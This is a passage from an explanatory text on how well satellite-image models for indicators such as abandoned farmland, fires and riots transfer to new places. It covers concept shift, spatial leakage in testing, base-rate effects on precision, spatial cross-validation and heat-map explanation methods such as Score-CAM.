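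If P(y|x) shifts, images can look exactly as before but mean something else, which is called concept shift. Suppose that 70% of the bare fields in one region are abandoned because of a war, but only 10% are in another region, where farmers regularly rest their land. A model trained in the war zone gives a bare field a score of about 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 it marks every bare field as abandoned. Its precision, the share of marked fields that are actually abandoned, is 70% in the war zone. In the peaceful region, 100 of every 1,000 fields it marks are abandoned and the other 900 are resting, so precision falls to 10%. Comparing images of bare fields from the two regions would not reveal this drop.

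Someone has to visit a sample of the bare fields to learn how many are abandoned. Inspectors who visited 100 chosen at random would find about ten abandoned, give or take six, and the developers could lower the score accordingly. Another ten thousand pictures of the peaceful region wouldn't help, because they would add thousands of bare fields whose status nobody knows.

Those labels would correct the score but wouldn't identify the abandoned fields. A model that now gives every bare field a score of 0.1 raises no false alarms, but it misses all 100 abandoned fields. To tell abandoned fields from other bare ones, the model needs evidence that differs from field to field, such as whether each one had a crop in earlier years.

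The meaning of an image can also change while the model is used in the same region. If fighting reaches the peaceful region and farmers flee, the share of bare fields that are abandoned could jump from 10% to 70% within a season, while the fields look much as they did the year before. The labels used to train the model would then be out of date just when officials most want the indicator.

### The French swimming pools

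France's tax authority, the DGFiP, uses machine learning to find swimming pools that owners have not declared for tax. The software has mistaken solar panels and farm tarpaulins for pools or roofs, according to a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. It has also attributed some pools to a neighbour whose house stood closer than the owner's. The software works from aerial photographs with 25-centimetre pixels, far sharper than the images the conflict and riot networks used, so fine detail alone doesn't prevent it from confusing objects that look alike.

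The published error rates look contradictory. The DGFiP told the parliamentary rapporteurs that more than 60% of automatic detections are false. A tax officials' union put the error rate during the trial at three to four pools in ten, according to ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*. But the DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, an August 2022 summary of the trial, reports that over 94% of owners confirmed that their pool was taxable.

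The 60% figure describes the software's output. An official checks every detection before anyone writes to an owner, so the 94% figure describes only the cases left after officials removed those they recognised as wrong. The trial covered nine departments and led to nearly €10 million in tax on 20,356 additional pools.

The DGFiP deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms because a stricter setting would have missed more untaxed pools, which it considered unfair to people who pay the tax. This choice is sensible here because an official can check each alarm quickly by looking at a photograph and a tax record, but it would be reckless for an indicator that nobody can check from a desk.

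Both kinds of shift occurred in France. Blue roofs are common in the overseas departments, and the DGFiP said the algorithm had to be trained not to identify them as pools. It delayed using the software there until late 2024, partly for that reason and partly because it was waiting for new photographs. It considers the problem solved.

Under the tax rules, a pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and the owner could not move it without demolishing it. Two pools can look the same from the air even though only one meets that test, so officials often have to discuss the case with the owner.

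### A crop model on three continents

Since about 2023, developers have promised that pretraining would make models work better in new regions. Like the Nigerian network, these models use transfer learning, but they first train on a huge number of unlabelled satellite images instead of photographs, typically by filling in patches that the training program has hidden. Developers then fine-tune them on a much smaller labelled set for one task. Because the pretraining images come from all over the world, developers expect a new region to differ less from what the model has already processed.

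In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far, on the crop-mapping version of Prithvi, a pretrained model from NASA and IBM. This version has about 600 million weights and was fine-tuned on roughly 5,000 samples, all from the United States. It uses three images of a place from different dates to assign each pixel to one of 13 classes, including corn, forest and fallow land. They applied it unchanged to 37 sites in 12 countries, as a ministry that downloaded it would, and compared the results with regional crop maps.

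| Region | Sites | Pixels classified correctly | Average F1 across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 65% | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 46% | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 40% | 0.25 |

The two measures rank the regions differently because a few classes cover most of the Canadian scenes. A model can classify those correctly and still miss nearly every minor crop. Some of the apparent errors come from the regional maps, which define crops differently, and the European one is only about 80% accurate.

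To isolate the effect of timing, the team then ran the model twice for the same year at eight sites, once with images from the growing season and once with images from outside it. The fields and the reference map stayed the same. At Urbana, in the Illinois corn belt, accuracy fell from 76% with the growing-season images to 10% with the others. The model marked 28% of the scene as fallow or idle, with an average confidence of 0.60, and none of that was correct. An analyst searching for abandoned farmland would have mistaken winter fields for a district in collapse. The released model takes in neither dates nor coordinates, so only the images themselves indicate the season.

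The algorithm's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. At Kearney in Nebraska, accuracy dropped from 84% to 36%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.76. Across the eight sites, pixels that the algorithm got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.50 covered between 12% and 51% of the off-season map, depending on the site.

A different measure of uncertainty did rise at all eight sites when the images came from the wrong season. To calculate it, the team ran the model 20 times with random parts of its final layers switched off, averaged the results and measured how widely the average spread across the classes. This measure would still be hard to use as an alarm. Kearney's off-season value was lower than the in-season values at six of the eight sites, so no single cutoff separates good timing from bad. A user would need a reliable in-season result from the same place for comparison.

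Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the decline between continents to mistimed images. Their experiment shows that bad timing can cause a decline that large, but not that it caused this one. At the two European sites, out of eight in total, the model reached only 43% and 56% even with images from the right season. Something other than timing is limiting the model there, perhaps the crops, the size of the fields or the class definitions.

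### Does global pretraining help?

The newer, larger Prithvi model helps somewhat, beating its predecessor by about 6 percentage points in the United States and 11 in Europe. The gain was larger farther from the training area, but still far too small to make up for the accuracy lost with distance.

A model trained in one part of a US state can do poorly in another part of the same state. Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, fine-tuned three pretrained models in one part of a state and tested them in another part. They scored the maps by the area that the map and the reference both assign to a class, as a percentage of the area that either assigns to it. On crops, SpectralGPT averaged 26% in North Carolina, 24% in Minnesota and 7% in California. On fallow land, it scored zero in Iowa and North Carolina, 3% in California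 and 24% in Minnesota.

Prithvi scored zero on fallow land in all four states, but that result deserves less weight because the model also scored below 1 on open water in North Carolina, where SpectralGPT scored 90. Water is among the easiest things to recognise from above, so Prithvi's failure to find it probably has a cause other than the change in landscape, such as a problem in the fine-tuning. The team ran each model only once and is still checking its results for the third model, SatMAE.

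WorldCereal, a crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency, is a good counterexample. It adopted a small pretrained model called Presto, which Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned and tested on countries left out of the training. In *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, they report that it outperformed conventional models and generalised well to new places and years. Presto receives 18 months of data for each pixel, including radar and weather, and WorldCereal's labels come from many countries, whereas the crop version of Prithvi had three images and American labels. The difference in labels may matter more than the pretraining, although neither study separates the two.

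Studies of poverty show a similar pattern. Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2022), in *Using Satellite Imagery to Understand and Promote Sustainable Development*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the models generally explained more than 70% of the local variation in wealth. That figure doesn't show whether the models work in countries they weren't trained on, which Christopher Yeh and colleagues tested in Africa in 2020. Their model explained about 70% of the variation in village wealth in such countries, but it had trained on surveys from many other African countries, which made the task much easier than if it had trained on a single country on another continent. A metal roof may indicate a richer household where most roofs are thatch, but not where every house has one, and a model can learn this difference only from labels that cover both kinds of place.

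Picking the best pretrained model from published scores is difficult. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least 5 points apart for what appeared to be the same model and benchmark. In 18 of them, the gap was 10 points or more.

### Fallow land and fires in conflict zones

The crop tests are relevant to one of the most popular indicators of instability, farmland abandoned because of fighting. To map such land, a model first has to find idle fields, and then someone has to establish why they are idle. The results from Urbana and from Shang and colleagues concern only the first step, and the models often failed at it even in the United States, where labels are plentiful. The second step is harder because drought, a fall in crop prices or a son's job in the city can also leave a field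 idle, and the field may look the same in every case.

Burned ground raises the same problem. Fire leaves char and ash and removes green leaves, so near-infrared reflectance drops sharply. This happens whether a militia has burned a village's crops or a farmer has cleared stubble before planting, as farmers across much of the African savanna do every dry season. The Sudan fire detector described earlier can therefore correctly detect a fire that a reader of its map blames on the wrong people.

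Context can help distinguish attacks from farm burning. Burned roofs suggest an attack more strongly than burned fields do, and wet-season fires are more suspicious than dry-season ones because farmers rarely burn in the wet season. But these rules depend on local custom, so an analyst who applies rules learned in Darfur to the Central African Republic may make the same error as the model. And if an armed group attacks during the burning season, the burn marks it leaves will be hard to distinguish from those left by farmers.

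### What improves transfer, and by how much

Kolluru and colleagues measured several remedies on the same crop model. The last row of the table comes from earlier studies that they summarise.

| Change | Effect on the share of pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Images from the growing season instead of outside it | 3 to 66 points higher at eight sites, 27 on average |
| Images 75 days apart instead of 15 | 60% instead of 49% |
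| Newer and larger pretrained model | 4 to 11 points higher, depending on the region |
| Merging classes that the model confuses | 8 points higher on average |
| Adapting the model to the new region | 6 to 20 points higher, on this measure or on F1 |

The easiest way to improve results substantially is to choose the right image dates, which requires only a local crop calendar. Spacing the images across the season matters because crops differ in how they grow and ripen, and three images taken within a month look nearly identical. Clouds limit which dates are usable. In a simulation, the model stayed reliable when clouds or shadows covered less than 15% of the scene and became unreliable above 25%.

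Merging classes requires no retraining, but part of the gain in accuracy comes from no longer counting confusion between the merged classes as an error. Merging can also remove the information a user wants. One of the three mergers combined fallow land with alfalfa, a fodder crop. That may be acceptable for estimating food supply, but the map is useless as an indicator of abandonment because it puts abandoned fields and growing fodder in the same class.

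A longer time series distinguishes fallow fields from abandoned ones more directly. A fallow field is planted again after a season or two, while an abandoned one stays uncultivated and slowly fills with shrubs. But the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts land as temporarily fallow for up to five years, and an indicator that waited that long to be sure would be too late to be much use to aid agencies. Analysts can shorten the wait by comparing neighbouring fields. If one field in a village is bare, its owner may be resting it, but if every field is bare in a year of good rain, something else has probably happened.

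A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves and records the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. The echo depends more on the surface's roughness, moisture and structure than on its colour. Freshly ploughed soil is rougher than undisturbed soil, so radar can sometimes reveal that someone has worked a field that looks bare in an ordinary image. Presto's inputs include radar, but WorldCereal's overall results combine radar with optical and weather data, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from radar alone.

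Retraining on local labels is the only item on the list that can correct a change in meaning, but estimates of how many labels it needs vary widely. The studies that Kolluru and colleagues cite typically needed about 3,000 labelled samples per class in the new region to restore accuracy, which would come to 39,000 for a map with 13 classes. Burke and colleagues found that 30 to 50 high-quality samples could be enough to stabilise a model's performance. Much depends on the task, because estimating one quantity is easier than telling 13 kinds of land apart. In a war zone, even 30 to 50 samples are difficult to collect, because each may require a dangerous journey or a phone call that is hard to arrange, and the labels may be accurate only until the front line moves.

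## How test accuracy can overstate performance in a new place

A ministry that can't collect labels in a war zone will probably rely on the accuracy figure the developers published. They measured it on images held back from training, so it carries over to a new place only if those images differ from the training images about as much as images of the new place do. In many studies they differ much less, because they show the same neighbourhoods or fields as the training images, or others a few hundred metres away. The model then scores higher than it would elsewhere. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this problem, called spatial leakage, on the Californian farmland.

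### One riot network, three accuracy figures

A model's reported accuracy can depend heavily on how it is tested. In 2024, Warnke and Runfola trained and tested three versions of their riot network and reported accuracies of 97%, 89% and 65%.

For the first version, they used 18,631 riots and protests. For each one, they cut out a riot square centred on the neighbourhood, as described earlier, but took ten no-riot squares from the same image instead of one, making 204,941 squares in total. The events came from only 1,089 neighbourhoods, so each neighbourhood appears about 17 times on average, always as the same square kilometre photographed on a different day. The Saddar district of Karachi had 278 events, central Athens 247 and Jongno in Seoul 240.

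The first version classified 97.39% of the held-back squares correctly. About ten in eleven of those squares were "no riot", so a program that always answered "no riot" would have scored 91%. Recall and precision are more informative here. The network found 2,741 of the 3,646 riot squares (75% recall), and 2,741 of the 2,904 squares it flagged were riot squares (94% precision). For the second version, Warnke and Runfola used equal numbers of riot and no-riot squares from 24 countries, and the network scored the 89% quoted earlier.

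Neither test accounts for the repeated neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood has five images, and each has a one-in-five chance of landing in the test set, the chance that a test image has none of the other four in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Streets and roofs hardly change from one month to the next, so a network can do well on such a test by recognising a neighbourhood such as Saddar, which doesn't help it in a city missing from its training data. The no-riot squares repeat too. Three neighbourhoods in Seoul account for 686 events, and so for several thousand no-riot squares, which must overlap because they all come from the same metropolitan area.

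Warnke and Runfola were aware of the problem. In an appendix, they trained a third version on just one riot square and one no-riot square per neighbourhood, with these results on the held-back squares:

| | Scored as riot | Scored as no riot |
|---|---|---|
| Riot or protest site | 154 | 46 |
| Other site | 105 | 131 |

The network classified 285 of 436 squares correctly, or 65.37%. (The appendix text gives 67.37%, but the four counts support the lower figure.) Answering "no riot" every time would have scored 54%. With a test this small, chance could shift the result by four or five percentage points either way.

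The developers point out that recall barely changed, from 75% in the first test to 77%, and conclude that the network still found meaningful features. This leaves out false alarms, which rose from 0.4% of the other sites with the first version to 44% with the third. Part of this increase comes from the different mix of training squares, which affects how likely a network is to output "riot". The second version is a fairer comparison because, like the third, it was trained on equal numbers of riot and other squares. From the second version to the third, recall fell from 89% to 77% and the false-alarm rate rose from 11% to 44%.

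### What the 65% figure can and cannot support

Leakage is probably not the only cause of the drop. The third version had about 1% as many squares as the first, and a network with so few examples would probably do worse even on a test full of familiar neighbourhoods. In tuning runs with 1,000 randomly chosen events, the settings that Warnke and Runfola later used produced a recall of 47% and a precision of 63%, compared with 75% and 94% on the full set. But a random 1,000 events also contain fewer repeats of each neighbourhood, so these runs don't separate the effects of leakage and having less data either.

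A different split of the images would show how much of the drop is due to leakage. The team could hold back every image of a fifth of the neighbourhoods and train on every image of the rest. The training set would stay about as large as before, but the test neighbourhoods would all be new to the network. The study doesn't include this test, so leakage's share of the drop remains unknown.

The 65% figure may also be too high for a new city. ACLED divides Beirut into about a dozen neighbourhoods, so a test square from one may lie next to a training square from another. The choice of no-riot squares may also make the task easier. Each had to be at least 10 kilometres from the riot site, in an area with more than 300 inhabitants per square kilometre, a limit low enough to include suburbs. This makes it easier for the network to classify images by telling city centres from outskirts, the possibility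 raised earlier. Holding out whole cities wouldn't expose this shortcut, since it works in a new city too.

A better check would be to score a simple rule that uses only distance from the city centre. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, recommends this kind of comparison, with a baseline model that uses only spatial information. If the distance rule also reached 65%, the satellite images would not have improved on distance alone.

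The no-riot squares came from other places, not from the same neighbourhoods on quiet days, so the network had little chance to learn when a riot was coming. Warnke and Runfola acknowledge that it predicts only where in a city riots are likely. An official who reads "24 to 48 hours before the event" might easily mistake the prediction for a two-day warning.

The confidence scores are of limited use for spotting countries where the network does badly. Average confidence tended to rise with accuracy across the 24 countries, and the developers suggest using it as a relative guide. Russia was the only outlier. Its accuracy was 78%, lower than in other countries with similar scores. The developers suspect state control of the news, in which case some of the apparent errors could be protests that the network flagged and nobody reported. The Russian test also had only 132 squares, so chance could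 account for about seven points either way. The network had trained on squares from all 24 countries, so the link between confidence and accuracy might not hold in other countries.

### How many alarms would be right

Even if the first version's error rates carried over perfectly to a new city, its 94% precision would not. In the test, about one square in eleven was a riot site. A government that screens whole cities would find them far rarer. Let r be the recall, f the share of other sites that raise a false alarm, and p the base rate. Then

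precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose an official screens 100,000 urban squares, of which one in 1,000 is a true case. At the first version's rates, the network finds 75 of the 100 true cases and raises a false alarm at 0.44% of the other 99,900 squares, which comes to 436. Only 75 of the 511 alarms are right, so precision falls from 94% to about 15%. This happens even though the network's error rates are unchanged, because there are far more squares where it can raise a false alarm.

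With the rates from the one-image-per-neighbourhood test, precision is already down to the same level, about 15%, when one square in eleven is a true case. In 1,100 squares with 100 true cases, the network finds 77 of them and raises 445 false alarms. The table gives precision at other base rates.

| True cases among the squares screened | First version (97% accuracy) | Second version (89%) | Third version (65%) |
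|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 89% | 63% |
| 1 in 11 | 95% | 46% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

(The first version's precision in its own test was 94% and not 95% because riot sites were slightly rarer there than one in eleven.)

We can also compare the versions by dividing r by f, which gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a place is a true case. The factor is about 172 for the first version, 8 for the second and 1.7 for the third. An alarm from the third version raises a 9% chance of a true case to 15%. That increase might help an analyst decide which of two districts to look at first, but it is a poor reason to send police to either.

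Accuracy is a misleading measure for events this rare. If one square in 1,000 is a true case, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, while the first version is right 99.5% of the time.

All of this assumes that r and f stay the same when the network is used in a new place, and the third test suggests they may not. A user therefore needs a base rate from the place being screened and error rates from a test under similar conditions.

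### Why nearby test points are too easy

Places close together tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Neighbouring fields share soil and weather, and neighbouring streets often date from the same decade. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (Schratz, Becker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a crop map trained on 2,000 pixels from 100 fields. If the developers pick test pixels at random, nearly all will lie in fields that also supplied training pixels. Test accuracy can then overstate how well the model identifies crops in the other fields a user wants to map, where a different farmer may have planted at a different time.

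The usual way to test a model on limited data is cross-validation. Developers divide the labelled examples into, say, five groups called folds. They train on four folds, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served once as the test. They then average the five results. The main methods differ in how they form the folds:

- **Random testing** assigns each example to a fold by chance, regardless of where it lies.
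- **Blocked testing** divides the map into blocks and puts everything in a block into the same fold. A block can be a square on a grid, but it can also be a natural unit such as a field or a neighbourhood.
- **Buffered testing** removes all training examples within a chosen distance of the test point, for instance 10 kilometres.
- **Leave-one-region-out testing** holds back a whole city, province or country, trains on the others, and repeats this for each region in turn.

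People often call the last three spatial cross-validation. In blocked testing, a test point near the edge of its block can still have a training point just across the boundary. A buffer prevents this but also shrinks the training set, so a lower score may partly reflect having less training data, as it may for the third riot network.

### Gaps measured in other fields

Ecologists and geographers have compared these methods much more often than conflict researchers have. The table gives some of their results. Higher numbers are better in every row.

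| What the model predicted | Measure | Random test | Test places held apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species in Sweden | F1 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Landslides in Ecuador | AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Nematode worms in soil, worldwide | R² | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Leaf area per unit of leaf mass, worldwide | R² | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Forest biomass in central Africa | R² | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The landslide result comes from Schratz and colleagues, whose text gives the second figure as 0.64 but whose program output shows 0.61. They explain that random test points may lie on the same slope as the training points, or even in the same landslide. The last three rows are earlier results collected in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026).

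In the Swedish case, as in the riot study, the stricter test also left the model with less to learn from. Abdi and Wang (2025), in *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting*, used pixels from several thousand forest plots. F1 was 0.93 when they split the pixels at random, but 0.68 when they kept all the pixels from a plot together. They attribute the lower score to scarce data on the rarer species, which is plausible, since only 46 of their plots were dominated by aspen.

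They then tried square blocks of different sizes. F1 was 0.82 with 60-metre blocks and between 0.63 and 0.71 with blocks of 100 to 200 metres. They chose the 60-metre blocks as the best balance between separation and enough training data, and reported 0.82 as their final result. But they had enlarged some of the plots to circles 60 metres across, which almost always cross the edge of a 60-metre block. Pixels from one plot could therefore still end up in both the training and test data, so 0.82 is probably too high for a forest the model has no plots in.

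Leakage can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, compared five network designs on 408 image tiles. They scored each design from 0 to 1 by how much its map overlapped the reference map. Keeping runs of neighbouring tiles together when splitting the data lowered the score by up to 0.095 compared with a random split, which was more than the difference between the designs. An agency comparing two suppliers could therefore be misled if only one had used a random split.

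Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, tested colour and near-infrared cameras for self-driving farm machinery on Korean farmland. When there was leakage, with recordings of the same plots in both the training and test sets, near-infrared seemed better at finding the edges of rice paddies. The advantage disappeared when Kang trained and tested on separate sites, because the near-infrared model had gained more from having trained on the test sites.

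Tests for leakage don't always find it. Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) checked for leakage in *Fields of The World*, their dataset of field boundaries from 24 countries. They had assigned image patches about 1.5 kilometres wide to the training and test sets in three-by-three blocks. If leakage were inflating the results, test patches next to a training patch should have scored higher than patches in the middle of a test block. The researchers found no significant difference in any country.

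This is good evidence that immediate neighbours weren't inflating the scores. It doesn't show that the model would work far away, because even the middle patches lay only about 1.5 kilometres from possible training patches. In the same study, a model trained only on fields in the Netherlands achieved an overlap of only 0.04 in Cambodia and Vietnam. Fine-tuning on local labels raised this to 0.48. A model trained on all the countries except those two reached 0.43 without any local labels. Variety in the training data made up for most of the missing local labels, much as it seems to have done for WorldCereal.

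### The objection that spatial tests are too harsh

Although random tests are often too easy, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that developers should not always hold places apart. In their view, a map's accuracy is an average over every place on it, including the many that lie close to a training point. Testing only at points far from the training data measures the map where it is worst, and so understates the accuracy of the whole.

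They supported this with an experiment that treated an existing map of forest biomass as the truth. The map covered a part of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres. They drew 500 cells from it as training data, built a model, and compared its predictions with the true value in every cell. This gave them the model's real error, which they could compare with the error that each testing method estimated. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts, with training cells in a regular pattern, scattered at random or clustered.

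Random cross-validation came close to the real error when the training cells were regularly spaced or scattered. It underestimated the error when they were clustered, because each test cell had training cells nearby and most of the map didn't. Blocked and buffered testing overestimated the error in all three layouts, and buffered testing did so severely. Its buffer had a radius of 350 kilometres, which removes about a quarter of the region from training when the test point is in the middle. Only a separate random sample of cells from the map gave the correct error on average in every layout. Current guidelines are also based on such probability samples, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026).

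The experiment is convincing for maps of a region where the labels are well spread, but it has less bearing on a model meant for use elsewhere. Rolf points out that the two sides are partly answering different questions. One wants the average accuracy of a particular map, and the other wants to know how well a model will work where it has no labels. Random tests can be misleading for the second purpose even if spatial tests are misleading for the first. Kang makes the same point about farm machinery, which meets the conditions that Wadoux and colleagues consider too pessimistic when it enters a new field.

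Most real cases lie between a well-sampled region and an entirely new one. Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment and added two layouts, one with moderate clustering and one in which all the training points lay outside the area to be mapped. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, and choosing the folds so that test points lie at similar distances from the remaining training points. If half the villages on a map are more than 40 kilometres from any training village, about half the test villages should be too. The distances on the map then determine how hard the test is, so nobody has to decide that in advance.

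For indicators of instability, harder tests will usually give a more accurate estimate of performance, because labels from a country at war come mostly from towns that journalists or aid workers can reach, while the map also covers everywhere else. Even a blocked test may overstate performance if the model will be used in another country. Parajuli and colleagues treat their random and blocked results as upper and lower bounds on performance, which is reasonable within the Kathmandu Valley. In a country with different roofs and newspapers, performance could fall well below the lower bound.

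### Marking where an accuracy figure applies

A well-chosen test still produces one average for the whole map, and a user may care about a district that looks nothing like the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking an "area of applicability", where the error measured by cross-validation should hold on average. The map can still show predictions outside this area, but nobody has tested the model on similar places.

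The method compares places by the model's inputs, such as rainfall or road density. The analyst puts the inputs on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter more to the model. Each place's values then define a point, and places with similar values lie close together even if they are on different continents. To calculate the dissimilarity index for each place on the map, the analyst finds the distance from its point to the nearest training point and divides it by the average distance between training points.

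Suppose a district differs from its nearest training point by 0.3 on one weighted input and 0.4 on another. The distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If training points are 2.0 apart on average, the index is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. A second district that differs by 1.2 and 1.6 on the same inputs has a distance of 2.0 and an index of 1.0.

The cutoff comes from cross-validation. The analyst calculates the same index for the test points in each fold to measure how unfamiliar they were. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a place more dissimilar than anything observed during cross-validation falls outside the area of applicability. If the cutoff is 0.6, the first district is inside and the second is outside.

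The choice of folds therefore affects both the accuracy figure and the area it applies to. Random folds usually give a high accuracy that applies only to a small area, because the test points were all close to training points. Blocked folds tend to give a lower accuracy that applies to a larger area. Either result can be honest, as long as the developers don't claim the random-fold accuracy for the larger area.

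The method is seriously limited for indicators of instability because it can detect covariate shift but not concept shift, in which familiar inputs are linked to different outcomes. The bare fields in the peaceful region described earlier would fall inside the area of applicability, even though 90% of the alarms there were false. Linnenbrink and colleagues similarly warn that a new region can seem familiar when the model lacks an important input.

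Convolutional networks also make it harder to measure how much two places differ. The riot network's inputs are raw pixel values, and distances between them mean little because moving the image a few metres changes nearly all of them. An analyst could instead compare the numbers from one of the network's later layers. But two neighbourhoods that differ only in ways the network ignores would then have the same numbers, which is a problem if those differences matter for riots in the new country.

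### Choosing a test for the intended use

Schratz and colleagues advise developers to choose a test that imitates the way people will use the model. For an indicator of instability, the main cases are these:

| What the user wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How will the model do on new images of places it has trained on? | Split the images at random |
| How will it do in other neighbourhoods or fields of the same area? | Hold back whole neighbourhoods or fields |
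| How will it do in parts of the map far from any label? | Use blocks or buffers, with distances matched to the map |
| How will it do in a country without labels? | Hold back one country at a time |
| How will it do next year? | Train on earlier years and test on a later one |
| How accurate is the finished map on average? | Check a random sample of places from the whole map |

Some uses require holding out data in two ways at once. For example, a government that wants to forecast next year's riots in a new country needs a model tested on a country left out of training, in a year later than any in the training data.

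The riot network's scores of 97% and 89% are for new images of places that were mostly in its training data already. The 65% is closer to what a user would get in other neighbourhoods of the same cities, though the small training set may have lowered it. The 2024 study gives no figure for a country without labels, but Warnke and Runfola could produce one without new images by training on 23 of their 24 countries, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this until each country had been the test. Kerner and colleagues suggest reporting results by country and giving the lowest score as well as the average. A government about to use the network somewhere new should look at the lowest score first, because it can't know in advance whether its own country will be another case like Russia.

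## What explanation methods show and fail to show

Even a well-designed test doesn't show what a model responds to. The riot network might reach the same 65% accuracy in unfamiliar neighbourhoods either by separating city centres from suburbs or by detecting something actually associated with unrest. Researchers can try to find out which by applying a separate method to the finished model to produce a post hoc explanation, usually a heat map. Alternatively, they can build an interpretable model, whose intermediate steps a person can read and check.

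### Explaining a finished model

Most post hoc methods take a trained network, one image and one class, such as "riot", and return a number for each part of the image. High numbers mark the parts that raised the score for that class the most. The methods calculate this contribution in different ways.

Grad-CAM uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which is several hundred coarse grids called activation maps. Each map shows where in the image one learned pattern occurs. For each map, the program calculates how much a small increase in each cell would raise the class score, and uses the average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. This takes a fraction of a second, but using a single weight for a whole map blurs separate objects together. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert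 and Demir, 2025) describes an image of five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, usually an all-black image. The program fades from the baseline to the real image, measures at each step how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and averages these sensitivities. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. The results for all pixels add up to the difference between the two images' scores, but each pixel's share depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, asphalt, water and shadow get almost no credit even if the score depends on them, because they barely differ from black.

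LIME divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, say 15, and makes many copies with random segments blanked out. It runs every copy through the network and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The output is one number per segment. This works badly on landscapes. If forest fills the image, blanking a few segments leaves plenty of forest, so the score hardly changes and every segment gets nearly the same small number.

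SHAP divides the score among image segments using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. A segment's share is the amount it adds to the score when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the segments one at a time. For example, a network might give a score of 0.2 with everything hidden, 0.3 with only a road visible, 0.4 with only a market visible and 0.9 with both visible. The road adds 0.1 if revealed first and 0.5 if revealed after the market, so its share is 0.3. The market adds 0.2 if revealed first and 0.6 if revealed after the road, so its share is 0.4. The two shares add up to 0.7, the difference between the scores with both visible and with everything hidden.

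An analyst who instead hid one thing at a time from the full image would conclude that the road matters by 0.5 and the market by 0.6. Both calculations are correct, so two explanations of the same score can differ without either containing a mistake. (Fifteen segments have 32,768 combinations of hidden and visible, so SHAP programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.)

Example-based methods return a training image instead of a heat map. In *Example-Based Explainable AI and its Application for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to sort Sentinel-2 images into ten classes, including forest, river and highway. It classified 95.7% of test images correctly. For each new image, their program searches the training images that the network puts in the same class and returns the one whose 32 values in the layer before the output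 are closest to the new image's. If the two images look nothing alike, the user has a reason to doubt the classification. For instance, when the network mistook a pasture for a river, the program returned an image from the wrong class.

A match can also be suspiciously close, which suggests that the same place is in both the training and the test data. The closest match for a riot image from Karachi's Saddar district would probably have been another picture of Saddar, and anyone who saw a few such pairs would have noticed the repeated neighbourhoods. The method helps much less when an image looks familiar but means something new. The closest match to a fallow field may be an abandoned field that looks just like it, and the user would be wrongly reassured.

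### Score-CAM, step by step

Warnke and Runfola chose Score-CAM to explain their riot network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, designed it to do without gradients, the sensitivities that Grad-CAM relies on. It uses trial runs instead:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the activation maps from the last convolutional layer. The riot network, a standard design called ResNet18, has 512 of them.
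2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by each enlarged map, which darkens the places where the map is low, and run every masked image through the network.
4. Use the score of each masked image for the class in question as the weight of its map.
5. Add up the weighted maps, set negative totals to zero, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

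Suppose the image masked with map A scores 0.9 for "riot" and the image masked with map B scores 0.1. A spot where A is 0.5 and B is 1.0 then gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 before rescaling. Patterns that produce a high riot score on their own therefore get the most weight in the final map.

The heat map has little detail, although it looks smooth. In ResNet18, one cell of the last activation maps corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, or roughly 100 metres on a side in these images. The cues that Warnke later described as typical, 30 to 40 metres across, would fill only part of a cell.

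### Blacking out the hot spots

To check whether the hot areas mattered, Warnke and Runfola blacked out every pixel with a Score-CAM value of at least 0.8 in their 6,490 held-back images and ran the network again. The mask covered 1.6% of an image on average, equivalent to a little over two football pitches in a square kilometre.

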